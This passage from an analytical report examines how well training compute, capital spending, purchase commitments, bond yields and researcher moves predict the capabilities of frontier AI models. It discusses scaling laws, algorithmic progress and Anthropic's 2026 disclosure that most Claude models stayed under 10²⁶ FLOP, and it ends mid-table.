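If OpenAI's 2024 ratio still held in 2025, its final runs together would have used an average of about 5 per cent of its fleet over the year. One run could have used far more while it lasted, so the ratio narrows the range in the table only a little. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Images of the site don't show how it is being used, because a hall running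 one enormous job looks the same from above as a hall running hundreds of experiments.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their compute. That would remove the largest uncertainty in the calculation.

### How much of the world's compute the leaders use

National and global totals of computing power are even less useful for predicting what a particular model can do, because the leading developers use a surprisingly small part of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that about 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI used an estimated 10 to 15 per cent of this, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent. With the AI laboratories of Google and Meta included, the total was probably still below half.

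In September 2026 Epoch published an estimate for each of the five:

| Developer | H100e in use, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

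The central estimates add up to 6.1 million chips, about 38 per cent of those then operating. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but around half of that served its cloud business, and some of the rest ran services such as recommendations. Other likely users are smaller developers, companies that run freely available models, and researchers in fields such as robotics and biology.

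Leading AI companies can increase their compute faster than the industry as a whole for a while by taking a larger share of the total. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. A ministry that followed only global chip sales would have underestimated how fast the leading companies' compute was growing.

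### Scaling laws

The case for using compute to predict ability rests on scaling laws. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, showed that a language model's loss falls smoothly as its training compute increases. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next.

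The relationship has the form

L(C) = L_min + k × C^(−b)

where C is training compute, L_min is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and k and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a widely used version in terms of the number of parameters N (the values a model adjusts in training) and the number of training tokens D:

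L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Training compute in FLOP is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If a developer chooses the best combination of N and D for each budget, the scaling exponent b is about 0.15, so every tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 per cent of the remaining reducible loss. The loss is then 1.91 at 10²⁴ FLOP, 1.85 at 10²⁵ and 1.80 at 10²⁶.

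A developer can fit such a curve to small, cheap runs and predict the loss of a large one before paying for it. Few forecasts in AI are as reliable. But the formula only describes text prediction. As training compute grows from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the right next token rises from 14.8 to 16.5 per cent. Those figures don't show whether the larger model can write a working program.

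### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Researchers disagree about whether abilities improve as smoothly as loss does. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of abilities that small models lacked and larger ones had, which they called emergent. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. If abilities generally arrive this way, we cannot predict what the next model will be able to do from its compute.

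Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues attributed emergent abilities to the scoring, as the first section described. They found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed for one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, which give no credit for a near miss. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues replied in 2024 that the scoring could not be the whole explanation. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value and then improved, even with continuous scores.

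Scores on a whole benchmark can also seem to jump, like those on the thirty-step task in the first section. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models and benchmarks on one scale by assuming that

score = σ(α × (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty, α a measure of how alike in difficulty the benchmark's tasks are, and σ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 100 per cent. They found that the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. Take a benchmark with α = 4 on which the best model starts one unit below the difficulty. Its successors over the next three years would score 2, 14, 60 and 93 per cent, counting the starting model, although capability rose by the same amount each year.

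The dispute matters less for forecasting than it seems to, because even if every ability improves smoothly on some scale, a forecaster has to know where the steep part of the curve begins. A benchmark on which every model so far has scored close to zero gives almost no information about that. Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, arguing that AI capability has no scale on which one unit always represents the same amount of improvement.

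### Tests of compute as a predictor

David Owen of Epoch AI tested how well training compute predicts benchmark scores in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024). He fitted curves of score against compute for eleven families of language models whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude, then used the curves to predict the scores of models with ten times more compute than those in the fit. The predictions of the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, were off by an average of 6 percentage points. Predictions for single tasks were off by an average of 18 points, which was still clearly better than chance.

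An error of 6 points is small enough to be useful, since a model predicted to score 60 per cent will usually score in the fifties or sixties. An error of 18 points on a single task is a bigger problem, because governments mostly worry about particular skills. If a model is predicted to find 40 per cent of the security flaws in a test, the true figure could be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent. Owen's results also come from before reinforcement learning became a major source of gains, so they show how well compute predicted performance when nearly all of it went into pretraining.

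One of the few later tests, a forum post titled *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, combined Epoch's compute estimates with time horizons published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate, here 50 per cent. Models with ten times more training compute had time horizons about five times longer, and compute accounted for 73 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.73). A model's release date predicted its time horizon better than its compute did.

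That last result weakens the case for compute as an indicator. Newer models are trained with more compute, but also with better methods, and the post could not separate the two effects. It gives the example of Qwen2 72B, which was trained with roughly the same compute as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer time horizon. When the author used only four GPT models, the gain for each tenfold increase in compute fell from about fivefold to 3.2-fold. The post also had no compute figures for o1, o3 or Claude 4, so it left out many of the models that would have best tested the relationship.

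Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier that year. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09 and GPT-5 of 2.65, a difference equal to a year of average progress. Ranking the two models by training compute would have put them in the wrong order. Epoch adds that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, even though the largest runs were growing about fivefold a year. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, were not clearly better than their rivals.

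### Gains that need little training compute

Reinforcement learning explains most of this. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. Around September 2024 they learned to train models to reason at length before answering, by rewarding correct solutions. Epoch estimates that the new methods cut the pretraining compute needed to reach a given level of performance to roughly a tenth. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining could match an older one with $200 million, when $2 million was spent on later training for each.

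An essay by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. The score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest problems of a mathematics benchmark. The extra training probably took less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Part of the gain came from o1 using more compute on each answer, which is not counted in training compute.

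Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that someone else used. A small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", but the usual count includes only the compute used to train the student. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. Synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another, has a similar effect. Microsoft trained its small model phi-4 on synthetic data from OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, and generating that data took the equivalent of about a quarter of phi-4's pretraining budget. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's finding that MiniMax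 had collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation.

Distillation mostly helps followers, because the student model needs a teacher that already exists. A developer with few chips can use it to get close to the best models but will find it hard to overtake them that way. Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for anyone using compute to predict capability, because the leaders can use it to move ahead. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. Growth in chip sales slowed over the same period (see the previous section). Some of the acceleration may be a delayed effect of chips bought in 2023, but anyone who used chip sales alone would have predicted a slowdown.

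### Effective compute

Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods and data that let a model reach the same capability with less compute. Analysts multiply training compute by the gain from algorithmic progress to get effective compute. If a developer uses four times as many FLOP as last year, and each FLOP achieves as much as three did then, effective compute has risen twelvefold.

Epoch AI estimates algorithmic progress at about threefold a year, with a range from two to six. Ho and colleagues, using their combined capability scale, estimated about sixfold. Compute is a weaker signal if the higher figure is right. With training compute growing 4.2-fold a year, physical compute accounts for about 57 per cent of the growth in effective compute (on a logarithmic scale) if algorithms improve threefold a year, and 44 per cent if they improve sixfold. The rest comes from algorithmic work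 inside AI developers, which satellite images and customs records don't capture.

At the higher, sixfold rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's current model after about 2.1 years at the threefold rate and 1.3 years at the sixfold rate, provided it learns the same methods.

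Estimates of algorithmic progress depend on how much compute recent models used, which developers seldom disclose. If outsiders' guesses are too high, algorithmic progress has been faster than estimated, because the models achieved their scores with less compute than assumed.

A small experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) shows where some of the gains come from. Patel and Han trained small models on different combinations of the published training recipe and the best public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made pretraining 12 times more efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The combined gain is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, well below the other estimates. The experiment covered only pretraining with public methods, and its largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, ten million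 times less than a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Patel and Han also think that the main benefit of better designs was to make very large runs possible, which a small-scale test can't measure. The importance of data makes jumps in capability harder to anticipate, because outsiders can't see when a developer has found a better way to filter its text.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that weaken the case for using training compute as an indicator. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The count includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification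 by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Kaplan explains the low figures by saying that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capability in recent years.

By the formula above, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 35 per cent utilisation needs about 18,600 H100e if it uses 8-bit numbers, or 37,000 if it uses 16-bit. That is 2 to 3 per cent of the fleet Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The three working halls at Huawei's Horinger campus, which Epoch estimated at 81,000 H100e, could on paper do between two and four such runs at once. Having only 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity is therefore not a good reason to rule out Horinger as a source of frontier models.

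"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of models from their prices, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. He also lowered his own estimate for the Claude Opus 4 series, which had been about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the work of some 50,000 H100s. He now thinks 25,000 more likely. To fit the new information, he had to assume that Anthropic trained with 16-bit instead of 8-bit numbers, that the chips serving its customers run at lower utilisation, and that the model was trained on half as much text for its size. His original assumptions were all plausible, and an outsider could not have checked them.

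The same mistake had been made before. In March 2025, Simon Willison (2025) published a correction from a writer who had heard from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger, but most of its 2026 releases still did not exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

Anthropic has a stake in the argument, since it has been asking legislators to lower the compute threshold at which their rules apply. But its claim is consistent with the GPT-5 evidence and with the sixfold rate of algorithmic progress. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan also predicts that a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without slowing its research or ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run.

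### What compute still limits

Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with his other statement because training the final model now costs little compared with finding out how to train it. GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI's total spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall.

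Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple equation for the relationship:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour, including work by AI systems, stayed the same, four times as much research compute would make progress about 1.9 times as fast (4^0.45). METR had estimated that AI itself caused 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that a developer whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more compute for experiments, and that once this is counted, AI's share falls below half. The exponents come from a model by Ryan Greenblatt and nobody has measured them precisely, though Tadepalli says his result does not depend on them. Whatever their exact values, algorithmic progress depends partly on compute, so an analyst who treats the two as separate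 causes will underestimate how much compute contributes.

In 2025, Epoch AI expected training runs to start growing again, this time because developers were increasing the compute they used for reinforcement learning about tenfold every three to five months. That pace was possible because they started from a very low base. Once reinforcement learning compute approaches the size of pretraining compute, further growth needs more chips. Anthropic's figures suggest that a year later most of its models had still not passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

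Total compute still separates the leading developers from the rest. OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost about 35 times as much as MiniMax's and 23 times as much as Z.ai's over roughly comparable periods. A developer that cannot afford thousands of experiments can copy methods that have become known, or distil a rival's model, but is poorly placed to discover the next method first. Within the leading group, total compute predicts capability much less well. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, but in November 2026 its best released model scored 179.4 on Anthropic's own capability index, against 176.4 for OpenAI's, though the two models ran under different settings. Meta had nearly as much compute as Anthropic but was still trying to catch up in May 2026.

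Compute data can therefore narrow down who could produce a capability jump to the few developers that can devote several hundred thousand H100e to research. This list changes slowly enough that forecasters can draw it up a year ahead from construction sites and chip sales. Estimating the largest single training run each developer could do no longer helps much, because a developer with only 20,000 H100e could reach 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in nine months. The list has to reflect who uses the chips, which isn't always their owner. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, along with part of Colossus 2, so anyone who had counted those chips as xAI's would have expected a jump from the wrong company.

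Compute data cannot show which of the candidates will succeed, or when. A new method of reinforcement learning, or a better way to choose training text, can produce a large gain within a few months on chips that the developer has had for a year. Compute data can, however, help show when progress may slow. Epoch calculates that if the two leading developers had a fifth of the world's AI compute and quadrupled it each year while the world's total only tripled, they would hold about 80 per cent within five years. The growth of their compute would then have to fall towards that of the chip industry, and outsiders could see this coming several years ahead.

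## Investment: capital spending, contracts and funding rounds

Listed companies must disclose their capital spending to shareholders, so a government can read the figures free of charge every three months. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on equipment and buildings between July and September 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Such figures seldom show whose model the money goes towards, and they largely describe the same chips that Epoch AI counts by other means.

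### When each kind of money signal appears

| Signal | Who publishes it, and when | Timing relative to the compute it pays for | If the statement is false (US law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending guidance | Listed companies, on quarterly results calls | Up to about two years before | Little risk, because the law protects forecasts that carry proper cautions |
| Purchase commitments and future leases | Listed companies, in quarterly filings | One to six years before | Top executives certify the filing, and a knowing lie is a crime |
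| Chip makers' revenue | Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, quarterly | About when the chips start work | As above |
| Debt deals | Borrowers, banks and the press, deal by deal | One to four years before | Lenders can sue for fraud |
| Venture rounds | Developers and the press, irregularly | Months to two years before | Investors can sue for fraud, but press leaks carry no penalty |
| Public-offering documents | The developer, once, with amendments | Mostly after | The company is liable even for honest errors that matter to investors |

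The four companies' combined guidance for 2026, meaning their own forecasts of capital spending, was at least $640 billion in January, $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October. The top of the range fell in October because Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion after other firms delivered data centre capacity late. All four expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely.

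These forecasts have been fairly accurate, though companies risk little by getting them wrong. On its *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), Alphabet disclaimed any obligation to update its forward-looking statements. In its *Form 8-K* (2026), it "furnished" its results release to the regulator without formally filing it, which keeps the release outside one of the main rules on false statements, but ordinary fraud law still applies.

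Chips start work some time after a company has spent the money on them. At the end of September 2026 Alphabet owned $145.3 billion of assets that were not yet in service, mostly computing infrastructure under construction or assembly. It was spending about $44 billion to $51 billion a quarter, which implies an average delay of very roughly eight to ten months between spending the money and putting the equipment to work. Google reported that 65 per cent of its infrastructure spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking and 35 per cent on data centres. Companies pay for buildings before they fill them, so a rising share for data centres would suggest larger chip installations later.

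### What companies have promised to buy

A purchase commitment is a contract to buy something later. It appears in a note to the accounts and reaches the balance sheet only when the supplier delivers. Sean (2026), in *Purchase Commitments, Explained*, compared the filings for 30 September 2026:

| Company | Purchase commitments | Leases not yet begun | Counting rule where price or volume can vary |
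|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $924.4 billion | $130.5 billion | Contractual maximum |
| Meta | $454.5 billion | $355.7 billion | Minimum |
| Amazon | $159.6 billion for property and equipment, $94.8 billion for energy, content and software | $164.9 billion | Minimum, without orders it can normally cancel |

Companies count purchase commitments under different rules, so their totals can't be added or ranked, and Microsoft gives no total. Amazon's schedule shows $63.9 billion of property and equipment payments for 2027, less than a third of what the company expects to spend that year. It expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026 and "meaningfully more" in 2027. Alphabet's total is too broad, because it includes content licences, parts for products it will sell to others, and energy contracts that run until 2054.

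The amount a company owes soon is more informative than its total commitments. Alphabet owes $213.4 billion within twelve months, slightly more than its capital budget for 2026, which supports its statement that spending will increase significantly in 2027. 金融界's *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元* (2026) reports that Alphabet's commitments and leases together have grown nearly eightfold in a year, but its computing capacity won't grow eightfold as a result, because much of the increase covers payments spread over many years.

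These totals are also easy to misread. In July 2026 a viral Nikkei article claimed that five American companies were hiding $1.65 trillion of debt. *No, Big Tech Isn’t Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt* (Leung, 2026) traced the sum to $821.4 billion of leases that had not begun and $829.2 billion of purchase and construction commitments. The companies' actual borrowing was about $430 billion. Alphabet's next filing alone raised the total from the same calculation to $2.14 trillion.

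Some of the largest projects are outside the accounts of the company that will use them. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own most of Hyperion, the Louisiana data centre that Meta is building for its own use. According to 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单”* (2026), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* analysis, the joint venture raised about $27 billion by selling bonds. Meta will start paying rent in 2029 under an initial four-year lease, which it can extend to 20 years. If it leaves early, it must compensate the bondholders for losses.

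The bond sale took place in October 2025. Epoch AI's record of the site begins in December 2024, so in this case it was visible in satellite images about ten months before the bond sale.

### From dollars to gigawatts

Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. A budget of $100 billion therefore buys

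$100 billion ÷ $38 billion per GW ≈ 2.6 GW of IT power

That is 3.3 million H100e at the density of Stargate Abilene (about 1,240 H100e per megawatt), nearly twice what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The cost is about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, which includes cooling, so the same budget buys 3.3 GW by that measure. Analysts have to check which measure an announcement uses, because the two differ by a quarter.

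The estimate uses one price per watt for all chips and sites. Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has barely changed over time, but actual costs still vary with bargaining, local wages and tax breaks. A buyer that paid a fifth less for its servers would spend about $33 billion per gigawatt, so $100 billion would buy 3 GW.

When estimating capacity from spending, what the money covers matters more than the exact price per gigawatt. Hyperion's joint venture pays for the buildings, power and cooling, while Meta supplies the chips. At $12 billion per gigawatt, the venture's $27 billion in bonds covers about 2.3 GW. The same sum would buy only 0.7 GW of complete data centre, including chips.

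A developer that spends a venture round on renting compute gets several times more of it in the first year than if it spent the same sum on construction, but it has to pay again the next year. OpenAI's data centres drew 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 and would have cost about $57 billion to build, while its reported cloud spending that year was $16.3 billion.

### The same chips, counted again

Suppose Microsoft buys $10 billion worth of Nvidia chips and rents them to OpenAI. The purchase adds to Microsoft's capital spending, Nvidia's revenue and Epoch AI's estimate of chips sold, which starts from that revenue. The rental later adds to OpenAI's cloud bill. If an analyst treated the four increases as independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, the combined ratio would be 16. Because all four come from the same purchase, the combined ratio should be little more than 2.

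Capital spending is also a noisier indicator than compute itself. Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion of capital spending in the third quarter, and even the cloud division buys ordinary servers. The company that owns the chips may also not be the one developing models with them. Amazon and Microsoft are two of the four big spenders, but neither is among the five developers for which Epoch AI estimates compute. Three of those five, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, are not among the big spenders.

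Financial data provide information that satellite images cannot in two cases. Long supply contracts can appear before anyone has chosen a building site. Alphabet's agreements to reserve production capacity for its equipment, for example, run until 2032. Public-offering documents, such as those of MiniMax and Z.ai, show how a developer divides its budget. Anthropic, which was amending its offering document in November 2026, has begun to make similar disclosures.

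### Whether money predicts better models

No published study seems to have tested whether a developer's funding or capital spending predicts the performance of its later models. Such a study would be hard to do well because there are few developers, their funding rose together, and richer developers also had better researchers and more data. The few comparisons that exist give conflicting results.

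Very large differences in funding correspond to differences in capability, as the gap between OpenAI's research budget and those of MiniMax and Z.ai shows. Among well-funded developers, the relationship between spending and capability is weak. Meta has spent tens of billions of dollars a year on infrastructure for several years, but it described Muse Wonder, launched in the third quarter of 2026, as "our first frontier model" (Meta, 2026).

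Total investment in AI can wrongly suggest that the field is cooling. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype* cites figures from Stanford University's AI Index showing that total private investment in AI fell to $96 billion in 2023, the year GPT-4 was released, while investment in generative AI, which includes language models, grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion.

### Interest rates as a forecast

A different approach is to ask what investors expect and to read the answer from prices. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, proposed using real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. In standard economic theory these follow approximately

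r = ρ + m + γ × g

where ρ is people's impatience, m the yearly risk of extinction, g expected growth in consumption, and γ how quickly extra consumption loses its value to someone who is getting richer. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. Both expectations reduce saving and push interest rates up.

If γ = 1 and investors became certain that growth would stay at 2 per cent for five years and then jump to 30 per cent, the threshold Chow and colleagues use for transformative AI, the ten-year real rate would rise by 14 percentage points, because average growth over the decade would be 16 per cent instead of 2. If investors were less certain, the rate would rise less, but even a modest probability should have a visible effect. Chow and colleagues supported the theory with data on inflation-linked bonds from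 the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, in which higher real rates tended to precede faster growth, and with surveys of inflation expectations from 89 countries.

Real rates were low when Chow and colleagues wrote. In an earlier forum post, they concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) adopted the first explanation, citing a 30-year real rate of 1.6 per cent in May 2023. Neither explanation would have helped a government prepare for the next model, because the theory concerns economic upheaval over decades and can't predict whether a program will be able to find security flaws next spring.

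Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked for a faster reaction in US government bond yields. They measured how yields moved in the weeks around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, long-term yields fell, at some maturities by more than a tenth of a percentage point, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

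To test whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi picked random dates within the same years 5,000 times and repeated the calculation. In a window of 15 trading days on either side of the release, random dates produced equally extreme results about 4 per cent of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds. In a 30-day window the figure was 13 per cent, so the longer-lasting effect is less certain. The falls were concentrated in the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI closer.

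This looks like evidence that investors pay attention to AI progress, but yields moved in the opposite direction from the one Chow and colleagues predicted. Several explanations compete:

- Taken literally, the standard model implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or reduced the perceived chance of an extreme outcome.
- Caleb Maresca of New York University has a model in which AI gains go mainly to people who own shares, while others turn to safe bonds. His abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), describes a case in which growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent and the safe interest rate falls to near zero. An earlier model of his, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), had rates rising well before any breakthrough.
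- Howard Kung and James Paron, whose work The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* presents, have proposed with colleagues that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

The direction in which yields move may depend on whether the model is open or closed. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download.

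Bond yields are of little use as a warning if economists cannot agree whether they should rise or fall. The lead time is also short, since yields began to fall only 10 to 15 trading days before a model's release, perhaps because some outsiders had already tried it. The pattern appears only in the average of many releases. Yields often move by a tenth of a point within days for unrelated reasons, so nobody could have used them to recognise a single release in advance.

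### Money announced and money spent

In early 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sought as much as $7 trillion for chips and data centres. Epoch AI notes that investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief, and no fund of that size followed. At $38 billion per gigawatt, $7 trillion would have paid for 184 GW.

In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX announced Stargate and spoke of spending $500 billion over four years. Construction followed, but the headline sum was a poor guide to how much compute would be running after two years. Spending at an even pace would have reached about $230 billion by late November 2026. The first campus, Abilene, then had 824 MW of IT power, worth about $31 billion by Epoch AI's formula. The partners also have other sites, and spending rises late because chips, the most expensive part, come last. Also in January 2025, Microsoft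 paused construction on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin after work had started.

The figures are even harder to interpret when suppliers finance their own customers. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems. At a cost of $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, about $20 billion goes on servers and networking, so Nvidia's investment of up to $10 billion per gigawatt would have returned as much as half of the equipment price to the buyer. The same money could then appear as a funding round, an order and revenue. Two months later Nvidia warned that it might never sign a final agreement. That warning was in a certified quarterly filing, unlike the announcement, but it reached far fewer people.

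CFG describes two more obvious kinds of inflation. One is "AI washing", in which companies use the label for products that have little to do with AI, and the other is valuations that have run ahead of profits. A government should trust certified filings much more than funding announcements, even though filings are less specific, because an executive could go to prison for faking a purchase in a filing, while a developer risks little by faking an announcement.

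### The share price falls of autumn 2026

Share prices are the financial signal most people see first. On 5 November 2026 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5 per cent, to about 12 per cent below its October record (The Next Web, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) attributed the fall to worries about how companies would finance their AI spending, whether it would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

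Capability was rising throughout. In early October Stewart wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that the upward trend of the Epoch Capabilities Index was continuing "unabated". Four days after the Nasdaq's fall, Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2, which did 41.3 per cent of the paid freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index at least as well as a professional, up from the company's previous best public result of about 21 per cent. Share prices would have misled an analyst who used them to measure AI progress that week.

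One episode is weak evidence, but Chow and colleagues had given a general reason to expect this kind of failure. A share price depends on how good the technology is, who will keep the profits, and interest rates. Better AI can even lower an AI company's share price, for instance if competitors catch up or if higher interest rates make distant profits worth less today.

The sell-off may still help predict compute in 2028. Over the year to September 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had $62 billion left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year before, and in the third quarter all but Microsoft spent more cash than they took in. Further growth in capital spending will depend increasingly on lenders and shareholders. Meta already plans to raise cash by selling a new class of non-voting shares, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit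 profit amid AI race* (2026). If investors became unwilling to fund this spending, construction would slow first, and the supply of new chips would slow a year or more later. Contracts already signed would delay the effect. Alphabet, for example, has to make most of its $213 billion of contracted payments over the next year regardless of its share price.

### China

American capital markets make American developers unusually visible. In China, Alibaba and Tencent publish quarterly accounts, but ByteDance and Huawei are not listed, and much of the other money comes from the state or from a parent company. CFG gives private AI investment in 2023 as $67 billion in the United States and $7.8 billion in China. Those figures leave out a Chinese state plan for the AI industry worth one trillion yuan (about $138 billion), as well as DeepSeek, whose parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, funded its work.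 Venture rounds therefore gave no sign of DeepSeek before it released its R1 model in January 2025.

AI revenue partly indicates how much a developer can spend. Stewart reports an Epoch AI estimate that six leading Chinese companies earn about $11 billion a year from AI, against $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together. Revenue limits what a small independent developer such as Moonshot, which earns $1 billion, can spend without new investors. ByteDance and Alibaba don't face this limit because they can pay for AI with income from advertising and online shopping.

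Even a reliable investment figure in yuan would be hard to convert into compute. Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt does not apply well to data centers filled with Huawei processors or with smuggled Nvidia chips bought at a premium. These chips also differ widely in computing capacity per megawatt. Counting cooling units on satellite images is currently a more reliable way to estimate Chinese developers' compute, despite its wide margin of error.

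## Movements of researchers between organisations

Compute and investment data show which developers have the resources to build a better model, but not which of them know how. Satellite images can't reveal a training method, but the people who know it often change jobs publicly. A researcher who has seen a method work at one company can tell the next that it works and which variants failed, saving it months of experiments.

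Reasoning models are a good example of a researcher's move preceding a new AI capability. Noam Brown had helped to build programs that beat professionals at poker and played the negotiation game Diplomacy. In July 2023 he announced that he was joining OpenAI to make the methods behind those programs general. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Anyone who believed him had fourteen months' notice of which company would release such a model and what kind of ability it would have. But this example is easy to identify in hindsight. Researchers often announce ambitious plans, and there seems to be no count of how many fail.

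### Where the data come from

| Source | What it records | Typical delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
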